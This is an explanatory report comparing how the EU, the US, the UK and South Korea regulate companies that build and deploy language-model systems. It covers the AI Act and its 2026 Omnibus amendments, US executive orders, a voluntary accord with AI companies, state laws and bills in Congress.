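# What the EU, the US, the UK and South Korea require of companies that build and deploy language-model systems

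## What the four frameworks are and whom they address

A large language model is a program that learns patterns from large amounts of text and uses them to answer questions, write prose and code, and carry out computer tasks. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. A few companies train the most capable models. Many more businesses and public bodies build products on these models or use those products in their work.

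The European Union and South Korea have each passed a general law on artificial intelligence that binds companies that build and deploy language-model systems. The US federal government has no such law and uses presidential orders and voluntary agreements with companies. The United Kingdom relies mainly on a research institute that tests models with the consent of the companies that train them. A row-by-row comparison of the four can therefore mislead unless it states which companies each rule addresses and what legal force the rule has.

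### From the developer to the bank's customer

Three companies may be involved when a bank puts a customer-service assistant on its website. The *developer* trains the language model for general use. The *system provider* is a software firm that pays the developer for access to the model, adds instructions, connects it to account records, designs the chat window and sells the result under its own name. The bank is the *deployer*, because it uses the finished assistant to answer customers' questions about problems such as a blocked card.

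Statutes do not all use these labels. EU law calls the developer the "provider of a general-purpose AI model", where "general-purpose" means that the model can do many kinds of task. English versions of Korean law use "deployer" for a business that offers products built on another firm's AI, which fits the software firm better than the bank. One company can also hold several roles. OpenAI trains its own models and sells ChatGPT, so it is both developer and system provider. A bank whose own engineers build the assistant on a licensed model also takes on the software firm's role.

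A legislature can impose a duty at any of these links, and the choice depends a lot on who knows what. Before release, only the developer knows which data went into the model and what its staff found when they tested it for, say, usefulness in cyberattacks, so a duty to test and document has to start with the developer. The software firm cannot repeat that work but needs some of the results, so a law may also require the developer to pass information down the chain. The software firm decides what the assistant is for, what it refuses to do and whether it tells users that it is a machine. The bank can confine the assistant to questions about cards and opening hours or let it turn down loan applications, and it decides whether an employee reviews the rejections. The duties protect the customer, who normally has none under AI law.

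The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the AI Omnibus, amended the AI Act in July 2026 and, among other things, banned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban applies differently to providers and deployers. A provider breaks it by selling a system that is intended to produce such images, or one that foreseeably and repeatedly produces them and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system in order to make them. An advertising agency that makes lawful pictures with a badly safeguarded image generator therefore does not break the ban, even if the firm that sold the generator does.

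In *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, the technology reporter 김 (2026) described criticism that South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves it unclear which company must carry out which duty. A July 2026 bill would settle this for the labelling of AI-generated content. Developers would add a machine-readable mark, and firms that build services on their models would add one that people can recognise, as 안 (2026) reported in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*.

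The American and British arrangements deal almost exclusively with model developers. US officials ask developers of the most capable models for early access, and the British institute tests such models. The software firm and the bank have no role in either arrangement. The bank is still subject to older law on fraud, consumer protection and banking, which applies in all four jurisdictions whether a person or a machine answers the customer.

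### Training compute

Laws that put extra duties on the most capable models need a way to identify those models, preferably before release. The EU and South Korea both use *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers called parameters. During training, computers read text as tokens, which are short words or parts of longer ones. They predict the next token, measure the error and adjust the parameters to reduce it. Nearly all of this work is adding and multiplying numbers with fractional parts, which computers store in a format called floating point. One such addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP.

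Engineers estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training run. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more when the computers work out the correction. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, N counts only those. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

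FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOPS, or FLOP per second, measures a chip's speed. Writers often confuse the two. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish the training run above in about 18 days. They would take about 290 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the figure given for Korean law in *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide from the US Commercial Service, an export-promotion agency.

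Compute appeals to legislators because a developer can calculate it from its own plans before training starts. But it measures what went into a model, and a developer with better data or methods can get a stronger model with the same compute. The US government chose a different measure in June 2026. The National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models" by testing their cyber capabilities against a benchmark. This measures the danger more directly, but the outcome is harder to predict because the benchmark is classified. The law firm Linklaters (2026) warned that developers may not know the thresholds until the agency has made its determination.

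### What kind of instrument each one is

The EU's AI Act is a regulation, so the same text binds companies in all 27 member states without national legislation. An EU directive, by contrast, sets a result and leaves each country to legislate for it. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopt regulations together, and both must approve any general revision. The Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Omnibus in November 2025, and the two bodies adopted it the following July. The Act also lets the Commission amend the list of high-risk uses and the training-compute threshold that identifies the most capable models. It does so through "delegated acts", which take effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. Much of the material around the Act has less force, including the Commission's guidelines on how to read it and the "AI Pact",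 described on the European Commission's *AI Act* page, through which companies may volunteer to meet the key obligations.

EU law also distinguishes between rules that are *in force* and rules that already *apply*. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts begin to apply on different dates, and a company need not comply with a part before its date. The first eight bans took effect in February 2025. The rules on AI models became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The ban on non-consensual sexual images followed on 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). According to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), a grace period ended the same day for generative systems that were already on the market in August, and their providers must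 now mark their output as AI-made.

The duties for *high-risk* systems, those in listed fields such as hiring and credit where errors can seriously harm people, do not apply yet. Legislators postponed them because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late. The reference page *Digital Omnibus on AI* puts the delay at 16 months for the listed uses and 12 months for AI inside products that other EU safety law already covers. The duties now start in December 2027 and August 2028, respectively.

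South Korea's AI Basic Act is an ordinary statute of the National Assembly, accompanied by an Enforcement Decree. As is common in Korean law, the statute sets out the duties and the decree supplies the details, including the revenue and user numbers above which a foreign company must appoint a representative in the country. The government can therefore change such thresholds without a vote in the Assembly. The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT), which administers the Act, also issues guidelines, which rank below both the statute and the decree. The statute and decree have bound companies since 22 January 2026, but the ministry has promised a grace period of at least a year. Companies must still comply during this period, but according to the US Commercial Service's guide, officials will generally hold back investigations and fines except in cases of serious social harm, such as loss of life.

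South Korea is also still amending its AI Basic Act. Amendments that took effect on 21 July 2026 cover public bodies' purchases of AI products and support for people who have difficulty using AI (이데일리, *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는*, 2026). Another amendment, passed in October, mainly concerns the sharing of training data from government projects, according to 이 (2026) in *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화*. Members of the Assembly filed nine more bills between late June and early August. In November the National AI Strategy Committee decided that the government should amend the Basic Act and other existing laws before it drafts new ones. The exceptions are defence and national security, which fall outside the Act and will get separate legislation (김, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*, 2026).

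In a US executive order, the President instructs federal agencies, using powers that the Constitution or Congress has already granted. An order cannot create a crime, and it can oblige a private company to act only where a statute lets the President do so. The order of 29 September 2026 is typical. It tells agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in their letters, websites and reports, but companies may still call their products what they like. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the legal definition stays the same. The two terms can therefore be read as equivalent in recent US documents.

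Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026), is the order that matters most for developers. It directs agencies to set up a framework, voluntary for developers, for examining the most advanced models before public release. The examination can last up to a month, according to Newsday (2026). An official has since said that the framework is final (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*).

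Orders can still pressure companies indirectly. The government is a large customer, and Linklaters expects new federal cybersecurity directives to end up in its suppliers' contracts. The June order also directs prosecutors to prioritize computer crimes committed with AI, under statutes that already apply to everyone.

Older comparisons often describe a stricter American regime, which was accurate at the time. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* dates to 30 October 2023, required developers of the largest models to report on their training and testing. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets a President require information from industry. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the reporting duty. He did not need a vote in Congress, and a President would not need one to replace the voluntary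 framework of 2026. Linklaters likewise tells its clients that the current order forbids compulsory government clearance of AI models, but that a President can revise or repeal it at any time.

In addition to the orders, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a one-page accord in September 2026. Trump called it "morally binding", meaning that it is not legally binding, according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). Binding federal rules for developers would have to come from Congress, where members had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September, according to Bullis's *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026). States can also pass binding AI laws. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*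 (2026) lists a December 2025 order against what the administration considers the "costly compliance regime" these state laws create.

The British framework centres on the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, who test leading models before and after release. Many older texts call it the AI Safety Institute, its name until February 2025. AISI has never had legal powers, so it cannot demand access to a model, delay a release or fine anyone. Its access depends on what developers agree to, and its findings take effect only when a developer or a minister acts on them.

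### Status on 6 December 2026

| Jurisdiction | Main instrument | Does it bind private companies? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act, a regulation, as amended by the AI Omnibus | Yes | In force since August 2024. Bans and rules on AI models apply; most high-risk duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| United States (federal) | Executive Order 14409, with a voluntary accord between the President and AI companies | No. It directs agencies, and developers may decline to take part | In force since June 2026. Early-access framework final, according to an official |
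| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute, a government research body | No | Operating. Tests models by agreement with developers |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act and its Enforcement Decree | Yes | In force since 22 January 2026. Most investigations and fines deferred for at least a year |

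## The European Union's case for binding duties before release

When the European Union adopted the AI Act in 2024, regulators elsewhere had mostly issued ethics guidelines and recommendations, as the legal scholar Smuha noted in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*. EU legislators gave their reasons for going further in the Act's recitals, the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that explain it without imposing duties.

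### Safe before sale

Companies that sell toys, lifts or medical devices in Europe must make sure their products are safe before selling them. Many products fall under common rules from 2008 known as the New Legislative Framework. The legislature sets a general requirement, such as that a lift must stop safely if a cable breaks. Standards bodies then work out the technical details, with industry engineers doing much of the drafting. A manufacturer that follows the resulting standard gets a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities treat the product as lawful unless they can show otherwise. The manufacturer checks the product, brings in an accredited outside body if the law requires one, attaches the CE mark and can then sell in every member state. The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) ties its rules for high-risk AI to this framework in recital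 9.

The European Commission argues that holding companies liable for harm under existing law gives people some protection, but not enough. People often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision, so a rejected job applicant may be unable to tell whether the system treated them unfairly. If a hiring system marks down older applicants, each rejection looks ordinary on its own. Someone has to test the system on many applicants to notice the pattern, and the company that builds it can do this before the system rejects any real applicants.

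The comparison with lifts is imperfect, though. Engineers know how a lift can fail at its one job, but there is no settled test for whether a language model will give dangerous advice in one of the thousands of jobs it can do. Product-safety law works well only if somebody can write the standards, and the standards for AI are late.

### One law for 27 countries

The recitals are also about trade, partly because the EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power. Most of the AI Act rests on a treaty article that allows common rules for the internal market. In recital 3, the European Parliament and Council noted that some member states were already considering their own AI laws and warned that diverging rules would fragment the market. A French firm selling CV-sorting software in ten countries might then have had to comply with ten different laws.

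The Act therefore restricts governments as well as companies. A member state may not limit the development, sale or use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly allows it. For example, a country may give workers stronger protection against their employers' use of AI.

### Who judges the risk

Defenders of binding law argue that a developer should not be the sole judge of its own risks, because a company that has spent years on a product has an interest in finding it safe. The Act only partly reflects this argument. It sets the criteria and gives officials access to the company's documentation, but it leaves most of the assessment to the company. Among the listed high-risk uses, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, can currently require an outside assessor, according to recital 43 of the AI Omnibus (formally the *Digital Omnibus on AI*). Companies that make hiring or credit systems,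 for example, assess their own products.

Developers of language models must meet their duties under the Act by the time they place a model on the European market, but they do not need a licence or official approval to release it. The Act does not cover research, testing or development before that point, except for tests in real-world conditions, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

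### A law about uses, with a chapter about models

The European Commission's original proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems by what people use them for. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring. It allowed high-risk systems, such as hiring software and safety components in lifts, only if they met requirements that included data quality and human oversight. A third group, which includes chatbots, had to meet transparency duties, mainly to let people know that they are dealing with AI. The proposal placed no duties on all other systems, which the Commission estimated at the time would make up 85% of AI systems.

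General-purpose language models did not fit this scheme, because the same model can both write a poem and rank job applicants. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, when the proposal was well advanced. The Council adopted its negotiating position six days later and Parliament followed in June 2023, according to European Sources Online. That November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the underlying models and proposed codes of conduct instead. The compromise of December 2023 combines binding rules with a code of practice that developers can use to show that they comply. A separate chapter sets duties for every developer of a general-purpose model, chiefly to document the model and respect copyright, and adds safety duties for the most capable models.

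### The standing of the Code of Practice

The European Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. According to the Commission, thirteen independent experts led the drafting, with more than 1,400 participants from industry, universities, civil society and governments. The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models. A chapter on safety and security is for the few developers whose models carry "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable models.

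A developer can refuse to sign the Code but remains bound by the Act. A European harmonised standard would be the strongest proof of compliance under the amended *Article 53*, as published online by the European Commission, because it brings the same presumption of conformity that a lift manufacturer gets. No such standard for models exists yet. Until one does, developers may rely on the Code, but under recital 41 of the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. The Commission could therefore in principle find that a company followed the Code and still broke the Act, though it has said that it will concentrate on whether signatories keep their commitments.

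A developer that does not sign the Code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the European Commission then assesses. The Commission expects the developer to report its measures to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, and to explain how they satisfy the Act. One way to do this is a gap analysis that compares those measures with the Code's. The developer can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models, since officials will know less about how the developer works.

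The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI. Meta is not on the list. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and must prove by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

Under the original Act, the Commission could have approved the Code and given it "general validity" across the EU, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 117 Implementation of harmonised codes of practice by the EU Commission*. The AI Omnibus removed that power, and the Commission now only publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate.

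### How the AI Omnibus came about

The Omnibus grew out of a wider campaign to cut regulation. In October 2024, EU leaders called for action on two reports about Europe's economy by the former Italian prime ministers Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi. The following month they asked for a "simplification revolution", according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Council announcement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service. The Commission has since proposed ten packages of amendments on subjects from farming to chemicals.

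The Commission published the AI proposal on 19 November 2025, less than nine months before the high-risk duties were due to start (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). It wanted the duties to begin some months after it had confirmed that enough standards and guidance were available, and by a final deadline in any case. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but it will arrive even if the standards are late again, in which case the Commission can write its own technical specifications.

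Negotiators had hoped to finish in April 2026, but they disagreed over AI in products that other EU safety law already covers. They reached a deal on 7 May after nine hours of talks, Reuters (2026) reported. Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties would have started to apply.

Besides moving dates and adding the ban on sexual images, the Omnibus changed several duties:

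- Companies no longer have to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it. They must take measures to support staff training, but need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge.
- AI in industrial machinery will follow the EU's machinery rules, to which the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements. For other products, such as lifts and toys, the Commission may switch off duties in the AI Act that duplicate existing safety law.
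- Firms somewhat too large to count as small or medium-sized may now use simplified paperwork. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the limits as fewer than 750 employees and either €150 million in turnover or €129 million in assets. The Commission had estimated that 8,250 more companies would benefit.
- The AI Office, rather than national authorities, now supervises most products whose maker also trained the underlying model, such as ChatGPT.

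### The timetable

*Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that the extra time for marking AI-generated content did not delay the other transparency duties, which started in August 2026. The full timetable below is current as of 6 December 2026.

| Date | What starts | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First eight bans; duty on staff knowledge of AI, since softened | Applies |
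| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models | Applies |
| 2 August 2026 | Fines for model developers; transparency duties, including marking by new generative systems | Applies |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material; marking by generative systems sold before August 2026 | Applies |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 | Not yet |
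| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring and credit | Moved from 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products such as lifts and toys | Moved from 2 August 2027 |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities | Not yet |

### Objections and replies

European businesses complain that overlapping rules make it harder to compete with American and Asian rivals, according to Kiprinform's *EU reaches tentative deal to simplify AI Act*. The legislators partly conceded this in the Omnibus, describing the compliance burden as heavier than expected. The Act covers anyone who sells AI in the EU, wherever the company is based, so defenders can reply that American competitors face the same duties there. The burden is still unequal, because an American start-up can grow at home first and deal with the Act once it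 can afford lawyers, while a European one normally has to comply as soon as it has customers.

The missing standards are a more practical problem. Without them, a company that builds a hiring system has to guess what the Act's general wording requires, and it gets no presumption of conformity even if it guesses correctly. According to the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026), EU legislators postponed the duties for this reason, and the new dates should help ensure that the standards come first.

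Lobbying may well have helped to secure the Omnibus's delay, but the largest model developers did not get everything they wanted. Reuters described the new rules as "watered-down" and reported that critics saw Europe caving in to Big Tech. US Vice President JD Vance had also warned at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry. But the campaign behind the Omnibus goes back to the Letta and Draghi reports, which EU leaders took up in October 2024, before Donald Trump won his second term. The Omnibus also left the dates for model developers unchanged, although the largest of them are American. An industry group quoted by Euronews (2025) complained that the proposal did not even raise the "outdated" computing threshold for systemic-risk models.

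Consumer advocates object to the delay. Agustín Reyna, who heads the European consumer organisation BEUC, told Euronews that the proposal amounted to "deregulation almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech". Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the final deal makes innovation easier "without lowering the bar on safety", according to Finance Connect. The requirements for high-risk systems remain largely intact, but a system already on the market when they take effect is exempt until its design changes significantly, unless it is intended for public authorities. The delay therefore gives companies another 16 months to launch hiring and credit systems that may never have to comply. Frequent updates could end the exemption for many language-model products, depending on which updates count as significant.

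In the meantime, job applicants and borrowers can rely on data protection and discrimination law, but the Commission justifies the AI Act by arguing that these laws are not enough.

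## The United States' case for voluntary cooperation with developers

The Trump administration argues that the United States leads in AI because it has left developers free to build, and that requiring approval would put that lead at risk. In the June 2026 order, the Executive Office of the President attributed the lead to the industry's talent and to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Officials therefore ask for early access to the most capable models instead of requiring it.

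### The argument for asking

The main argument is competition with China. If a federal agency had to approve each new model, every American release would wait for the agency while Chinese developers kept to their own schedules. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported Trump's view that the race will have a winner and a loser, with no second place. The harm from waiting for approval would depend on the length of the delay, and the administration has itself accepted a voluntary review of up to 30 days. An approval rule would also apply to models that Chinese companies release in the United States, but not to those they offer at home.

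The administration also relies on existing laws that punish harm. The June order names laws against identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud. Someone who attacks a hospital's network with a chatbot's help commits the same crime as someone who writes the code alone, so prosecutors need no new law. But these laws apply mainly to the attacker, and only after the attack, and they do not require developers to check beforehand whether their models make such attacks easier.

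Cooperation may also teach agencies more than a reporting duty would. A company under a legal duty has reason to let its lawyers write the answer and to cover only what the law lists, while a willing company can let officials try an unreleased model and have its engineers explain a strange result. In return, the June order provides for sharing the government's classified assessments with developers. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the Vice President praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them. But a developer with alarming test results has the most to lose by showing them, and under a voluntary system it can decline.

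### Why an order needs a statute behind it

In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take over the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* because Congress had not given him that power and the Constitution leaves lawmaking to Congress. For the same reason, a President cannot order every AI developer to test its models without authorization from Congress.

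Even without a statute, a President can influence developers through things the government already controls, such as its purchases, grants and lawsuits, all of which Trump has used.

### October 2023: a duty to report

Under the Defense Production Act, Biden ordered the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models" (Federal Register, 2023). These were large, broadly trained models that could seriously endanger security, the economy or public health, for instance by helping non-experts make a biological weapon. Until the Secretary set other limits, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA.

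Developers had to report their training plans, who held the model's parameters and how they protected the parameters from theft. They also had to report the results of *red-teaming*, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Anyone who owned a very large computing cluster had to report it too. The main threshold was a theoretical speed of 10²⁰ operations per second, at which a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days.

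A developer did not need permission to release a model, even after reporting worrying test results. Until the government's standards institute issued guidance on red-teaming, a developer only had to hand over the results of tests it had chosen to run.

Critics doubted that a law passed to secure industrial supplies for national defence authorised open-ended reporting requirements for commercial software, and no court settled the question before the reporting duty ended. The rest of the order mostly gave instructions to agencies. The entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, classifies the order as applying primarily to government.

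### January 2025: repeal

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office (AFP, 2026). Three days later he signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179, which placed no requirements on companies. He told agencies to review what they had done under Biden's order and undo whatever stood in the way of American dominance in AI, and he gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. In the plan, released in July 2025, the White House called for examining and removing regulations that hold back American AI.

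### July 2025: the government as a customer

That month Trump also issued an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, telling agencies to buy only language models that meet two "Unbiased AI Principles". A model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Its developer must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

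In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance on the contract terms and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. New contracts for language models must require the seller to comply with the principles. The seller must provide basic documentation, including an acceptable-use policy and a description of the model and its limits, and give users a way to report answers that break the principles. It can show that it complies by disclosing material such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any user's question. Agencies should avoid demanding the model's parameters where they can. If a seller breaks the terms and fails to fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the seller for removing the system.

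Congress has long let the executive set conditions for what it buys, so these terms have a stronger legal basis than a general duty would. They bind only companies that choose to sell to the government. A software firm that sells an agency a chatbot built on another company's model would also need that company's help with the documents. Developers often sell agencies much the same model they sell to everyone else, so a term about how to train it can affect other customers. The neutrality principle is the hardest to apply, because people disagree about which judgements are ideological, and two agencies could reach different verdicts on the same answer.

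### December 2025: state laws and the order against them

Most binding duties written specifically for AI developers come from the states, which can regulate business within their borders unless federal law or the Constitution prevents it.

Two state laws matter most for developers of frontier models, the most capable models of their time. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who warn of dangers. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it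 closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither law requires developers to get permission before releasing a model.

Both laws have effects well beyond their states. Anyone can read a safety framework that a developer publishes for California, and few developers would give up either state's market to avoid the duties.

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an order against state AI laws that his administration considers burdensome. An executive order cannot override conflicting state laws as an act of Congress can, so he directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and the Secretary of Commerce to list them and withhold some broadband funding from the states that have them. He also told his advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would override state AI laws, with exceptions that included child safety.

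The Justice Department has since joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. A court can strike down a state law that violates the Constitution, for example by placing too heavy a burden on trade between states. Companies have to comply with a state law until a court strikes it down or temporarily blocks it.

EU legislators also feared a patchwork of laws and replaced it with common rules. The December order puts pressure on state rules before there are federal rules to replace them.

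### June 2026: early access without a licence

By spring 2026 the administration wanted to examine the most capable models before release, but its officials disagreed about how far to go. Tech Policy Press reported that some had publicly compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether companies may sell new medicines. On 21 May Trump called off the signing of an earlier draft of the executive order. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) quotes him as saying he did not want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead".

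On 2 June, Trump signed a revised order that shortened the voluntary review from 90 days to 30. Politico described the change as a victory for the industry, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). AFP reported that Google and Anthropic welcomed the order.

Most of the text assigns tasks to agencies. Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to design the framework for early access. The Treasury also had to form a clearinghouse where companies and agencies find and check software flaws and coordinate repairs. Officials are to help operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get AI tools for cyber defence, sometimes including the most capable models. Developers can help choose which "trusted partners" receive those models early.

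Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Agencies therefore cannot cite this part of the order as authority for a licensing scheme, but it does not ban licensing. Congress could still pass a licensing law, and Section 5 preserves any powers agencies already have.

### Licensing without published rules

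The main criticism of the framework is that it could work like a licensing system whose rules nobody outside the government can read. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, called the order "voluntary in form" but pointed to its classified benchmarks and pre-release review. A developer that hopes to sell to the government, or fears a stricter order later, may not feel free to refuse. If it takes part, it cannot tell in advance whether its model will pass the threshold.

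An ordinary licensing law would give the company more protection in some respects. The agency would normally have to publish its criteria and give reasons for a refusal, and the company could challenge the refusal in court. A company that only senses that officials are displeased has no decision to challenge. The order also creates no new right that anyone could enforce against the government, under a clause in Section 5 that most executive orders contain.

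The administration answers that the developer keeps the final decision. A developer can stay out of the framework, or release its model before the review ends, without breaking the order. The review has a time limit, and the order provides for confidentiality and trade-secret protection. Secrecy also makes sense because a published benchmark for hacking could help attackers and would let developers train their models for the test.

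Both sides have a point, because the order's text cannot show how officials will treat a company that declines to cooperate. The claim that the framework is voluntary would be much more convincing if a developer declined and then won its next federal contract on the usual terms.

### September 2026: the accord with six companies

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed a one-page accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and with OpenAI's president. Its title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which quotes much of the text. Each company promises to:

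- monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure that they do not hack into other systems
- give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls
- name an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and oversee the work

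*Trump releases AI accord with tech executives* (Singh, 2026) reports that the companies will also meet regularly to agree on standards. They committed to the controls whether or not a law requires them, and the accord states that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. Trump said about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and he would name someone to oversee the agreement. But the auditors report to the company's own board under the four commitments. Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

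A broken promise could still have legal consequences, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. A developer that advertised independent audits and never carried them out would risk such action. However, it is harder to prove that a company broke a vague promise, and critics told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord's language was vague. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on technology and society, called instead for legal liability, regulation and a change to the race between developers.

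Supporters of self-policing can point to OpenAI, which halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing. This shows that a company will sometimes accept a delay that no law requires. But the decision depended on OpenAI's judgement, because no federal AI law would have let officials make it instead.

Some companies seem to prefer promises of this kind to European ones. Meta signed the accord but not the EU's far more detailed Code of Practice, even though both are voluntary. Microsoft and Amazon signed the Code but are not among the accord's six companies.

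### Congress and the state laws after the midterms

Only Congress can override all state AI laws at once, and its attempts have failed so far. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Republican leaders then tried to put similar language into the annual defence bill and gave up in December, shortly before Trump signed his order.

The most ambitious attempt came in June 2026, two days after the order on early access, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would freeze state laws on AI development for three years, probably including both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. In exchange, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer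 Protections for Three Years* (2026). Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that the draft would also write existing federal programmes into law.

The proposal addressed a common objection to earlier attempts, that they would remove state duties without replacing them. Tech Times reported that House Democrats still rejected it within hours and that labour unions and consumer advocates opposed it. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By late September, the only AI measure that Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

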